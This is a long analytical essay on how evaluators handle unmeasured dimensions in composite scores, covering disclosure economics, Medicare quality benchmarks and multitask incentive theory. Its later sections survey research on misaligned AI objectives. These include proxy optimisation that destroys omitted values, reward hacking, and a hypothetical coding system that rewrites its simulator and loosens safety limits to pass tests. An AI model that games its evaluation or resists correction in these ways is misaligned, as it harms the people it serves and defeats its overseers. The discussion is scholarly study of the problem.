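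Missing-value rules apply only to dimensions on the evaluator's list. If the evaluator has never thought of a dimension, its weight is zero, so no penalty can encourage anyone to measure it. The people who do the work may still know about it. In *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents*, Wang, Jordan and colleagues (2024) ask when those people would want to tell the evaluator.

In their model, a company offers to pay an agent for a task. The agent knows what the task will cost it and accepts if the payment is higher, while the company knows only how costs are distributed. The agent knows of a metric that correlates with the cost, and decides whether to reveal that the company could observe it before the company sets its prices. If it does, the company can verify the metric for every task and pay accordingly, so the agent cannot reveal it for some tasks and hide it for others.

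Suppose a delivery is worth 150 to the company and costs the courier anything from 0 to 100, with all costs equally likely. The company's best single price is 75. The courier refuses the quarter of deliveries that cost more than 75 and earns an average of 28.1 per delivery offered, after costs. The table shows what happens when the courier reveals different metrics.

| What the company can observe | Prices | Courier's average gain | Company's average gain |
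|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75 | 28.1 | 56.3 |
| Whether the cost is above 75 | 100 if it is, otherwise 75 | 31.3 | 68.8 |
| Whether the cost is below 25 | 25 if it is, otherwise 87.5 | 22.7 | 70.3 |
| Whether the cost is above 65 | 100 if it is, otherwise 65 | 27.3 | 72.8 |
| Whether the cost is above 65, with noise | 100 if marked as high, otherwise 65 | 29.1 | 63.8 |

The courier reveals a metric that identifies the hardest deliveries, such as the number of stairs, because it raises the price for those and leaves the price for the rest unchanged. If a metric identifies the easiest deliveries, such as addresses on the courier's way home, the courier keeps it secret, because the company could use it to pay almost nothing extra for them, and the higher price elsewhere wouldn't make up for the loss.

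Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds under fairly general conditions, one of which is that the task must be worth neither too much nor too little to the company. If the delivery were worth 300, the company would already pay 100 for every delivery, and a new metric could only lower the price. Their example is a university that tells a government funder how many low-income students it admits, which suggests that its costs are high, but does not say how much it expects from private donors.

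The last two rows of the table show why both sides can do better with a noisy metric than with a secret one. If the company can see exactly which deliveries cost more than 65, the courier earns less than with a single price, and so prefers to keep the metric secret. But the courier may be able to add noise, so that the company sees the true label in about 54 per cent of cases and a random label, with the same overall frequencies, in the rest. About 70 per cent of the deliveries marked as expensive are then actually expensive, which is just enough for the company to keep paying 100 for them. The courier also receives 100 for some cheap deliveries that carry the wrong label.

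The company would gain even more from the exact metric, but the courier wouldn't reveal it. The arrangement therefore depends on the company's promise not to remove the noise once it knows what to look for. Wang and colleagues show that the noise also keeps individual values private, though neither side in the model cares about privacy for its own sake.

A week of public price data from the ride-hailing services Uber and Lyft in Boston in November 2018 illustrates the theory. In the scenario, a rival company that does not know that distance matters tries to attract Lyft's drivers, and Lyft's price represents the offer the rival has to beat. Drivers gained by revealing distance, whose correlation with price was only about 0.36. Sometimes they gained even more by revealing only whether a ride was shorter than some limit. They preferred to hide this cruder metric when the limit was very low,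 and at some intermediate limits they did best by adding noise to it.

The scenario is hypothetical, since real ride-hailing companies know about distance, and the result depends on how much the rival values each driver. It still suggests how an organisation representing drivers could work out which metrics to offer. The model covers payments rather than composite scores, but an adjustment for difficulty plays the same part in a score. A hospital has much more reason to tell an evaluator how to identify its sickest patients than how to identify its healthiest.

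### Tests that suit the agent

An agent that pays for a measurement usually also chooses the method. If it is allowed to hide bad results, it only cares whether the result is above the imputed value. If the evaluator fills blanks with 50, for example, an agent can buy either an exact measurement or a test that shows only whether its value is above 50. Half of all agents pass the test, and their average value is 75, so the evaluator should give them 75. The expected gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 25 = 3.75 points, the same as from the exact measurement. The agent will choose whichever is cheaper, and the evaluator may never learn whether an agent that passed has a value of 51 or 99.

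DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where the seller starts out uninformed and the buyer decides what to infer from non-disclosure. They show that the seller chooses the test and disclosure policy that minimise the value of an undisclosed asset, so simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market. The published version, *Test Design*, gives the example of a doctoral student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for a job and mentions the outcome only if it is favourable.

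DeMarzo and colleagues also find that a social planner could make the test more informative and reduce spending on tests by raising the pass mark. If values are spread evenly and everyone takes the test, a pass mark of 20 removes 48 per cent of the variance in the evaluator's estimates, while a pass mark of 50 removes 75 per cent. A monopoly certifier also sets a higher standard, but to maximise its revenue. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* likewise finds that agents seek very coarse evidence and certify only good news. When they gather evidence in secret, a certification fee never harms the evaluator and may help.

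Agents can also repeat a noisy test until they like the result. Suppose an agent's true value is 50 and the test's error is spread evenly between −20 and +20. A single result averages 50, but the best of three averages 60, which adds another 3 points to the composite at a weight of 0.3. The evaluator could correct for this if it knew how many tests the agent had taken. It could require agents to register each test before they know the outcome, but this amounts to compulsory disclosure and again makes agents reluctant to test at all.

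### Weighting a result by its reliability

Missing-value rules treat a dimension as either measured or unmeasured, but poor measurements fall somewhere in between. An evaluator can reflect this by replacing the result x with

ρx + (1 − ρ)v,

where ρ is the *reliability* of the measurement, the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between agents. A perfect measurement has a reliability of 1 and counts in full. A result that is pure noise has a reliability of 0, and the evaluator treats it like a blank. If v is the average of comparable agents, this formula gives the most accurate estimate that a weighted average of the two numbers can provide.

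Suppose surgeons differ in their patients' true risk of death, with an average of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. A death rate based on 20 operations has a reliability of about 0.14, rising to 0.63 with 200 operations and 0.89 with 1,000. If a surgeon has no deaths in 20 operations, the estimated risk falls only from 5 to 4.3 per cent. With no deaths in 200, it falls to 1.9 per cent. Because the death rate gains weight gradually as cases accumulate, the evaluator doesn't need to set a minimum number of cases below which it is ignored.

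Reliability weighting doesn't change which results an agent wants to reveal, because ρx + (1 − ρ)v is above v exactly when x is. But it lowers the dimension's effective weight to mρ, so an agent gains less by revealing a good result and has less reason to pay for a poor measurement. If a home must publish a survey with a reliability of 0.4 and the evaluator counts blanks as zero, the expected gain is 6 points instead of 15. Paying for an independent survey that raised the reliability to 0.8 would gain the home another 6 points.

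When the imputed value is the average, only agents with above-average results want better measurements. If the imputed value is 50 and the weight is 0.3, raising the reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 2.7 points to the score of an agent with a result of 80 and subtracts 2.7 points from the score of an agent with a result of 20. If the imputed value were zero, both agents would gain, but the score would be too low for almost every agent with an imperfect measurement.

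Manipulation is harder to allow for than random error, because agents manipulate a result more when it carries more weight. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik conclude that the evaluator should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than would seem best once the data have arrived.

Suppose agents differ in both quality and skill at gaming, and each inflates its result by its gaming skill times the weight the evaluator puts on the result. Let quality have a variance of 1 and gaming skill a variance of 4, uncorrelated with quality. An evaluator that responds to the data it gets will settle on a weight of 0.5. At that weight, gaming causes half of the variation in results, so their reliability is also 0.5, and the evaluator's estimates of quality have an average squared error of 0.50. If the evaluator instead commits to a weight of about 0.42,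 agents game less and the error falls to 0.46.

The commitment to a weight of 0.42 is hard to keep. At that weight the results have a reliability of 0.59, so once they are in, the evaluator would do better to weight them at 0.59. If agents expect this, they inflate their results more and the advantage of committing disappears. A published formula that the evaluator can't easily change may therefore be more accurate than case-by-case judgement.

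Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* extends this reasoning to scores with several features. Ball finds that the most accurate score gives some features less weight to discourage distortion, and others more weight to keep the score correct on average. For a newly measurable dimension, reducing the weight has a drawback that these models leave out. The reduction applies to whatever the agent can manipulate, which often includes a method the agent has just developed, so it also reduces the reward for developing one.

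### Methods that rivals can copy

Once someone has developed a method of measurement, others can use it too. Suppose 20 nursing homes would each gain 3.75 composite points from a way of measuring kindness, but the home that developed it would give up the equivalent of 10 points. The homes would gain 75 points in total, but none would develop the method alone. If the evaluator counted the missing kindness score as zero, each home would gain 15 points, enough to justify developing the method alone, though it would still prefer to wait for another home to do so.

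The incentive is weaker still if only ranks matter. The home that develops the method has an advantage only until its rivals adopt it, and after that the average home ranks no higher than before. Keeping the method secret rarely helps, because an evaluator is unlikely to accept a measurement that nobody else can examine or repeat. A home's result also means little until other homes have used the same method and their results can be compared.

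An evaluator can pay to develop a measurement method, share the cost among the agents, or temporarily reward those who adopt a method early. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, uses temporary rewards.

### Point floors for new measures in Medicare

The Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) adjusts Medicare's payments to doctors and other clinicians according to a composite score. One part of the score covers quality of care. In the traditional version of the programme, clinicians choose six quality measures from a long list, and each measure is worth up to 10 points. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, awards the points by comparing a clinician's result with a benchmark, usually the results others reported two years earlier.

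According to CMS's *2026 Quality Benchmarks User Guide*, a measure gets a benchmark only if at least 20 clinicians or groups report it in the same way, each with sufficiently complete data, at least 20 cases and a result above zero. If there is no earlier benchmark, CMS tries to create one from the current year's data. If it can't, the measure earns 0 points, or 3 for a small practice.

New measures are an exception. Clinicians who submit complete data receive at least 7 points in a measure's first year in the programme and at least 5 in its second, even if there is no benchmark. If CMS can create a benchmark, they keep that minimum and may earn up to 10 points. The table shows what this is worth to a clinician in a larger practice who is equally likely to fall into any tenth of the benchmark.

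| Measure's time in the programme | Points without a benchmark | Average points with a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 7 | 7.7 |
| Second year | 5 | 6.7 |
| Later | 0 | 5.9 |

The floor gives clinicians their actual points or 7, whichever is larger. They would get the same score if they could hide bad results and have 7 points imputed instead. But with the floor, CMS still receives the bad results and can use them for the benchmark. Secrecy encourages testing but loses information, and compulsory publication can discourage testing. The floor avoids both problems but makes scores less accurate for two years. In CMS's examples, a clinician with a result of 53 per cent on a first-year measure gets 7 points, while one with 99.99 per cent on an older measure without a benchmark gets none.

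After a measure's second year, reporting it is risky if few others do. A clinician who expects about 6 points from a measure with a benchmark would lose them all by switching to one that receives fewer than 20 reports. Each clinician's decision therefore depends on the others' decisions, as with costly tests, and a measure can remain without a benchmark because everyone expects it to.

The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *2026 Quality Measures and Benchmark Summaries* (2026) shows which measures are affected in one specialty. Of the 13 measures from the academy's registry, six have no benchmark, and all six concern treatment outcomes, such as whether patients regain their vision after cataract surgery. A measure of whether doctors record their patients' current medications does have a benchmark, but CMS caps it at 7 points because so many clinicians do well on it.

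The academy asks its members to report registry measures without benchmarks in addition to their core selection, to help develop future benchmarks. This carries little risk for their scores, because when clinicians submit more measures than required, only those with the most points count, under the regulation as reproduced by FindLaw (2025). But they still have to collect the data, and the resulting benchmark helps every eye doctor in the programme, including those who contributed nothing.

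For payment years 2019 to 2023, the same regulation gave 3 points to any measure with complete data but no benchmark. This was a small reward for reporting almost anything. The present floors concentrate the reward on a measure's first two years, when additional reports are most likely to be needed.

The floors for new measures do not always lead to a benchmark. According to a summary by MDinteractive (2026), a company that handles MIPS reporting, the final rule for 2027 removes 20 quality measures, including a patient-reported measure of person-centred primary care. The stated reason for removing that measure is that limited adoption made it impossible to create a benchmark. The summary mentions no change to the floors, but the traditional version of MIPS will end after the 2030 performance year.

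## How optimisation changes when a dimension stays unmeasured

Clinicians can create a benchmark for a new measure if enough of them report it, but nobody can currently create one for kindness in nursing homes. When no agent can make a dimension measurable, the missing-value rule cannot affect whether agents test or disclose it. The rule can still change how hard agents work on the measured dimensions, and so how much effort they have left for the unmeasured one.

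### Constants and weights

Write K again for the weighted sum of the measured dimensions and m for the weight of the unmeasured one. Suppose the evaluator pays p for each composite point, and a plan of effort e costs the agent C(e). If the evaluator fills the gap with a fixed value v, the agent chooses the plan with the highest

p[K(e) + mv] − C(e).

The term pmv is the same for every plan, so it cancels when the agent compares any two of them. The best plan therefore doesn't depend on v. Under exclusion, the agent instead maximises

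[p/(1 − m)]K(e) − C(e).

If the evaluator drops an unmeasured dimension of weight m and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, the party being scored has the same incentives as if the evaluator had given that dimension a fixed value and raised the pay per point from p to p/(1 − m). With m = 0.3, every remaining weight rises by 43 per cent.

The table applies this to the agent that scores 80 and 60 on its measured dimensions and whose K is 50. The last column gives the K it would need for a composite score of 70.

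| Rule | Composite score | Gain from one more point on the first dimension | K needed for a score of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | K | 0.4 | 70 |
| Zero, then a deduction of 5 points | K − 5 | 0.4 | 75 |
| Estimate of 50 | K + 15 | 0.4 | 55 |
| Exclusion | K/0.7 | 0.571 | 49 |
| Exclusion, then a deduction of 5 points | K/0.7 − 5 | 0.571 | 52.5 |

A fixed deduction for an unmeasured dimension affects effort only through the rule for applying it. A proportional deduction also affects effort directly, because taking 10 per cent off the score takes 10 per cent off every weight.

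An estimate is only a constant if the agent's own results don't affect it. The average of other agents' scores is therefore a constant, but a prediction from the agent's measured dimensions is not. If each extra point on the first dimension raises the predicted third value by 0.6, the first dimension's effective weight is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58, slightly more than if the third dimension were excluded. In a geometric mean, even a fixed value affects effort, since another point on the first dimension adds about 0.5 to the score under exclusion, 0.32 with an estimate of 50, and nothing if the missing value is set to zero.

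When pay rises with every point, excluding the unmeasured dimension strengthens incentives unless the evaluator also cuts the pay per point by 30 per cent. Giving the dimension a constant score affects only the agent's income, though the agent might leave the scheme if that income is low enough.

With a fixed threshold, constants matter too. If a bonus starts at 70, the agent already earns it under exclusion and can let K fall by a point. With an estimate of 50, it needs 5 more points of K, which it could get by raising its first result from 80 to 92.5. With a zero, it needs perfect results on both measured dimensions, so it may well give up. The rule with the largest weights may therefore produce less effort than a rule that leaves the agent just short of the bonus.

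When every agent in a ranking lacks the same dimension, using a shared constant and excluding the dimension produce the same order, because the first adds 15 to every score and the second divides every score by 0.7. Agents who care only about their rank therefore have the same incentives under either method. If only some agents lack the dimension, the choice matters. An agent that lacks it and trails a fully measured rival by 4 composite points needs 10 more points on the first dimension to catch up under a shared constant, but only 7 under exclusion.

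### Tasks that compete for effort

Putting more weight on the measured dimensions is a problem when it draws effort away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out the standard theory of this trade-off. They wanted to explain why so many employment contracts pay a fixed wage, even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to concentrate on the basic skills tested.

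In the model, an agent divides effort between tasks, and this effort is a burden to the agent. The evaluator benefits from all the tasks but observes only some results, with random error. It pays the agent a fixed sum plus a reward for each unit of measured performance. The agent dislikes risk, so random variation in pay is a burden too. The fixed sum only divides the total gain between the two parties. It doesn't affect effort, for the same reason that the constant in a composite score doesn't.

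When an agent has two tasks and only the first is measured, it raises its effort on that task until the burden of one more unit equals the reward for it, a. It works on the unmeasured task until one more unit is no longer worth doing for its own sake. This second condition assumes that people do some work willingly, an assumption that simpler models leave out. A teacher who cared only about pay would ignore creative thinking under any reward for test scores, so a larger reward could do no further harm to it.

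Suppose efforts e₁ and e₂ cost the agent

½(e₁² + e₂²) + ½e₁e₂,

and each unit of e₂ gives it satisfaction worth 1. The last term makes the tasks compete, because effort on one raises the cost of further effort on the other. The agent's two conditions are

a = e₁ + ½e₂ and 1 = e₂ + ½e₁,

which give e₁ = (4a − 2)/3 and e₂ = (4 − 2a)/3 for rewards between 0.5 and 2. At a = 1, the agent puts 0.67 into each task. If the evaluator excludes an unmeasured dimension with a weight of 0.3 and leaves the pay per point alone, a rises to 1/0.7 = 1.43. Measured effort then rises to 1.24 and unmeasured effort falls to 0.38. At a = 2 it would reach zero.

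To find the best reward, the evaluator has to weigh the gain on one task against the loss on the other. Write B₁ and B₂ for the value to the evaluator of another unit of effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how fast the marginal cost of each task rises with effort on that task, and C₁₂ shows how fast it rises with effort on the other. The agent's aversion to risk is r, and the variance of the measurement error is σ². Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best reward is

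a = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

The numerator is the value of the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured effort that the reward displaces. The denominator reduces the reward further when measurement is noisy and the agent dislikes risk. In the example, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are 1 and C₁₂ is ½. If each unit of effort on either task is worth 2 to the evaluator and there is no noise, the best reward is 2 − 1 = 1, half of what the measured task is worth. With rσ² = 1, it falls to 0.57. If the unmeasured task were worth more than 4 per unit, the best reward would be negative, in effect a fine for good measured results.

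Raising the reward from 1 to 1.43 would lower the joint gain of evaluator and agent slightly, from 2.67 to 2.54. Rewarding both tasks at their full value would raise the joint gain to 4.67, so most of the loss comes from the missing measurement, and no reward on the measured task can recover it.

The conclusion reverses when effort on one task makes the other easier. For example, a teacher who drills pupils in reading may find it easier to teach them to argue. The last cost term then becomes negative, −½e₁e₂. Without that term, the tasks are independent.

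| Relation between the tasks | Measured effort as a rises from 1 to 1.43 | Unmeasured effort | Best reward if each unit is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 0.67 to 1.24 | 0.67 to 0.38 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 to 1.43 | 1 to 1 | 2 |
| Complementary | 2 to 2.57 | 2 to 2.29 | 3 |

With complementary tasks, the evaluator should pay more for measured work than it is worth by itself, because the reward also increases the unmeasured work. Starting from a = 1, excluding the unmeasured dimension therefore moves the reward in the right direction when tasks are complementary and in the wrong direction when they compete. Assigning that dimension a fixed value leaves the reward unchanged. To weaken incentives, the evaluator has to pay less per composite point or use a proportional deduction that takes away more than the rescaling added.

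Which case applies depends on the work itself. Nursing home staff who must complete more medication checks per hour probably have less time to talk to residents. If the score instead rewards knowing residents' medical histories, the same conversations may both improve the score and show kindness. An evaluator can have some idea of whether a measured task competes with kindness or supports it, even if it can't measure kindness.

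### When even a small reward is too much

Holmstrom and Milgrom also examine an extreme case in which hours on different tasks are perfect substitutes for the agent, who cares about the total but not how it is divided. Their example is a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can check whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The contractor is willing to put in a certain amount of work without a bonus.

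If the job is worthless without some unmeasured effort, the owner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. Any bonus makes an hour spent on finishing early more attractive than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor puts all their effort into speed. This result holds even if the contractor doesn't mind risk, but it depends heavily on the assumption of perfect substitution. With the cost function of the earlier example, a small bonus moves only some of the effort.

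Weakening the reward is one of several remedies in the theory. An employer can also restrict competing activities, which gives the worker less reason to neglect the unmeasured task. Or it can divide the work, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another person the rest, with weak ones, even if the two are equally able. A nursing home, for example, could pay its laundry staff by results and its carers a salary. Dividing the work doesn't help if the same conversation with a resident has both a measurable and an unmeasurable side.

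### Distortion and risk

An evaluator can sometimes choose between a precise score that leaves something out and a fuller score that is noisy. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) uses a multitask model to describe performance measures by their distortion and risk. Distortion is how far a measure is from rewarding the agent's actions in proportion to their value, and risk is how much the measure varies for reasons the agent can't control.

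The composite with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 illustrates the difference. Suppose these weights are also the true value of a unit of effort on each dimension, the three efforts have separate costs of ½e², and the agent does nothing without a reward. Paying for all three dimensions would produce a net gain of 0.17. If the score covers only the first two and contains no noise, the best possible gain is 0.125, or 74 per cent of the gain from paying for all three, and the shortfall is due entirely to distortion.

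Excluding the third dimension doesn't change this distortion. It raises the first two weights in the same proportion, so their ratio stays at four to three, and work on the third dimension still earns nothing. If the evaluator lowers the pay per point by 30 per cent to offset the higher weights, the gain stays at 74 per cent of the maximum. Otherwise, the agent does too much of the measured work and the gain falls to 60 per cent. Exclusion can therefore do harm even when the tasks don't compete.

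Adding a noisy survey of the third dimension would remove the distortion but add risk. In this example, the fuller score is better only if rσ² is below about 0.12, where σ² is the variance that the survey's noise adds to the composite. If the agent is cautious and the survey is poor, the incomplete score could be the better basis for pay, even though readers learn less from it.

### An artificial optimiser

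The agents discussed so far have costs and some motives of their own, which keep them from pursuing the score without limit. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when the agent is a machine with neither.

They describe the world as a list of attributes. A person wants more of every attribute, but resources are limited, so the machine can't keep raising them all. The person gives the machine a *proxy objective* that depends on only some of the attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step until the objective reaches its highest feasible value, or raises it without end if there is no highest value.

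Their example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

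Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 2 and the other two attributes at 6, and no attribute can fall below zero. True utility is 16. If the machine moves to 5 on all four, utility rises to 20, the best possible. But the proxy objective has reached only 10, and the machine can raise it to 14.1 by moving to about 7.07 on the two rewarded attributes and zero on the others. True utility then falls to 14.1, below where it started. Someone who watched only the early stage would conclude that the objective worked well.

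The first theorem shows that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could still improve its objective by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which this does unlimited damage. Take any level of utility, however low. Suppose a large enough move in any direction leads either to an infeasible state or to one with utility below that level. Then optimising any fixed objective that omits an attribute eventually pushes utility below that level, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for this guarantee.

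A smaller example shows what the condition requires. Suppose the machine is rewarded for x but not for y, x + y can't exceed zero, and utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), where e is about 2.718. Utility starts at −2 when x and y are both zero, then falls to about −20 at x = 3 and y = −3, and to about −148 at x = 5 and y = −5. It falls because each further unit of x adds less utility than the one before, while each further unit lost from y lowers utility by more. If y can't fall below −3, utility stops falling at about −20.

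If utility were x + y, the same machine would do no harm, because each point lost on y would be matched by a point gained on x. A composite score with fixed weights assumes this kind of constant exchange. If the score states what the evaluator values, the theorem is therefore ruled out in some cases. It may still apply when each further point on a dimension uses more resources than the last, since Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that either falling benefits or rising resource use can produce the damaging pattern.

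In a weighted sum, the best state for this machine is the same whether the designer counts the omitted attribute as zero, estimates it or excludes it. Multiplying the objective by 1.43 doesn't change the machine's behaviour, because the machine has no other aim to weigh against it. It does change the behaviour of a carer who also wants to be kind.

### Proposed remedies and objections to the assumptions

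One remedy is to forbid the machine to change the attributes missing from its objective. In the recommendation example, diversity and well-being would stay at 6, and the machine could raise revenue and engagement only to about 3.74 each. True utility would reach 19.5, close to the maximum of 20. This remedy is difficult to apply because the set of attributes the machine must leave alone is large and partly unknown. It is also hard to check whether the machine has left an attribute unchanged when nobody can measure it.

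The other remedy is to let the person replace the objective, or switch the machine off, at regular intervals. These interventions alone guarantee nothing, since a wasteful machine could destroy an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine gives up omitted attributes only to improve rewarded ones. They advise rewarding the attributes where a small increase currently adds the most value for the resources it uses. At the start of the example, these are revenue and engagement. Once all four attributes are at 5, the person should stop the machine or change its objective.

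This works only if the machine changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond and does not resist the correction. Combining both remedies can lead to the best state in the model, but only if both sets of assumptions hold.

In the model, the person can include only a limited number of attributes in the objective at once, but can include any attribute at some point. If well-being can never enter the objective because it cannot be measured, the person cannot reward it when it becomes the most urgent concern, and can only protect it or stop the machine. To know when to stop, the person must still judge roughly how far well-being has fallen.

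The assumption most open to question is that all attributes compete for the same resources. The first theorem requires that the machine can gain something by lowering an omitted attribute. If a community's well-being keeps users engaged, the machine gains nothing by lowering it, so the theorem doesn't apply. As with Holmstrom and Milgrom's complementary tasks, applying the theory in practice requires knowing which attributes help or hinder each other.

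One participant in a discussion of the Alignment Newsletter issue that summarised the paper doubts that real systems optimise so completely, arguing that maximising expected utility in the real world is a poor model of the AI systems developers build by default. This objection applies more to the theory's account of extreme optimisation than to its account of the early stages. A system that stops optimising early won't drive well-being to its minimum, but may still push it too low.

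### Work from 2025 and 2026

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small misplaced reward, as well as an omission, can make an objective fail badly. In its main example, the objective gives a large reward M for reaching the real goal and a small reward for being at an intermediate stage. A machine that stays at the intermediate stage earns an average of M/20 per step. Reaching the goal earns M but then keeps the machine away from both rewards for a long time. If that period lasted 100 steps, the average would be about M/100 per step, so the machine would never leave the intermediate stage. Proxies in composite scores often carry this risk because many, such as research spending, are means to what the evaluator wants.

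In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the theory of competing tasks to the training of AI systems. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. In their model, a system divides a fixed budget of effort between dimensions of quality. A share λ of its motivation comes from the evaluation, and the rest comes from the designer's true aims, which training has partly instilled. Wang and Huang prove that such a system puts too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation doesn't measure.

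Their model can also be used to calculate the effect of excluding a dimension. If the true weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, λ is one half, and quality on each dimension is twice the square root of the effort spent on it, then ideally 26.5 per cent of the effort would go to the third dimension. If the evaluation rewards the first two dimensions at their true weights and omits the third, that share falls to 8.3 per cent. If it rescales the first two weights to sum to one, the share is 5.8 per cent. If λ were one, the share would be zero under either rule.

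Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools a system can use, because tools interact. If each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension, 10 tools produce 55 dimensions and 20 tools produce 210. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would then cover 91 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools, but only 48 per cent with 20. These percentages count all dimensions equally, so the loss is smaller if most of the interactions hardly matter. The argument is purely theoretical, and they leave controlled experiments to future work.

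Two of their claims seem too strong. They define an index as the ratio of a dimension's effective weight to its true weight, and say that a value above 1 predicts too much effort under certain conditions. But the budget is fixed, so a dimension with an index of 1.1 can still lose effort to one with an index of 3. In reply to a possible objection, they also say that an evaluation with a single overall score covers only one dimension. A composite score is also a single number, and it would reward each dimension properly if all of them were measured and correctly weighted, so the problem comes from leaving dimensions out.

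Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe objective must contain. They say it is unclear whether the dangerous scenarios in earlier work, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, are easy to avoid. In one hypothetical example, a coding system manages an energy grid and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrites the simulator, which makes a serious blackout more likely.

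They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, which lies between two baselines. The higher baseline is what the designer could expect from behaviour chosen without any information, such as a robot that falls over and lies still. The lower one is roughly what a very capable machine would produce if it pursued an arbitrary objective. Under their assumptions, an objective that avoids catastrophe on average must contain at least

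(1/p) × D(V, q)

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest average chance that a capable machine could bring about any one particular outcome, q is slightly above the lower baseline, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are.

The size of this minimum depends heavily on the inputs. With V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p of one in a million, D is 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. That would be a small obstacle, although meeting the minimum wouldn't make an objective safe. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes because most will turn out to be unattainable.

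The main theorem also assumes that the machine can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another. People don't learn values that way, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike the next. A second theorem allows the machine to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement may still be very large, but they leave more realistic forms of generalisation to later research.

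Their remedies overlap with the earlier ones. The designer can keep updating the objective as the machine acts, or limit how strongly the machine optimises, for instance by stopping training early or penalising behaviour that departs too far from a safe starting point. They prove that optimising even an objective with very little information can do better than uninformed behaviour, if the optimisation is weak enough and some uninformed choices are better than others. This resembles the argument for weak rewards on measured tasks, but the proof shows only that a suitable objective and degree of pressure exist. A designer would still have to find them.

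## Field evidence on effort and unmeasured dimensions

In theory, rewarding measured work harms unmeasured work only if the two compete for effort. To test this, researchers need data on an *unscored dimension*, one that earns the agent no points or pay but that researchers can still observe. They have obtained such data by secretly inspecting goods, reading patients' records and using a regulator's reports.

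### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers at five electronics and clock factories in the Chinese province of Fujian. The workers worked alone on simple jobs, such as packing wall clocks or fitting components into clock modules. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked at most 5 per cent of the goods and didn't record who had made them. For the experiment, inspectors secretly examined every item and recorded who had made it.

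After a period of normal work, each worker spent one round, usually a day, with a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, and another round with only a letter encouraging hard work. A random half of the workers received the bonus first, which came to about 40 per cent of base pay.

Workers produced 16.2 per cent more per hour with the bonus than with the letter alone. They also made more mistakes, 1.6 per 100 opportunities compared with 1.2. If each item allowed only one mistake, workers would have made about 15.7 per cent more good items per hour with the bonus, so an employer would probably still have gained unless defects were very expensive.

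The headline estimate, a 72.4 per cent rise in the defect rate, is much larger than this comparison suggests. It comes from a model that compares each worker's rounds on a logarithmic scale. A quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added 0.0000001 to every rate. On that scale, the difference between an hour with no defects and one with a single defect per 100 opportunities is very large. A change from the first to the second in only 6 of every 100 hours would account for the whole 72 per cent. Hong and colleagues report that the size of the added number doesn't matter and that the untransformed rates lead to the same qualitative conclusion, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

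The result also depended on how the factories normally paid. Workers on a fixed hourly wage produced 29.0 per cent more with the bonus, and their defect rate rose by 97.0 per cent on the same logarithmic scale. Workers already on piece rates produced only 3.7 per cent more, with no significant change in defects. The experiment did not assign these pay systems at random, and workers in the different factories also did different jobs, so something other than pay may explain part of the contrast. Each session lasted only about three days, and workers knew the bonus was temporary. They may have been more careless than under a permanent scheme, in which customers' complaints would eventually reach the factory.

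### Paid and unpaid care in English general practice

Evidence over a longer period comes from the Quality and Outcomes Framework, a British scheme that in 2004 linked up to a quarter of family doctors' income to quality targets. In *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011) used the electronic records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 activities that the scheme paid for and 19 that it did not. They projected the trends from 2000–1 to 2002–3 forward and compared them with what doctors did. The table shows the difference in percentage points of eligible patients.

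| Activity | First year of the scheme | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Paid measurements, such as blood pressure | +14.5 | +3.9 |
| Unpaid measurements | +0.3 | −5.6 |
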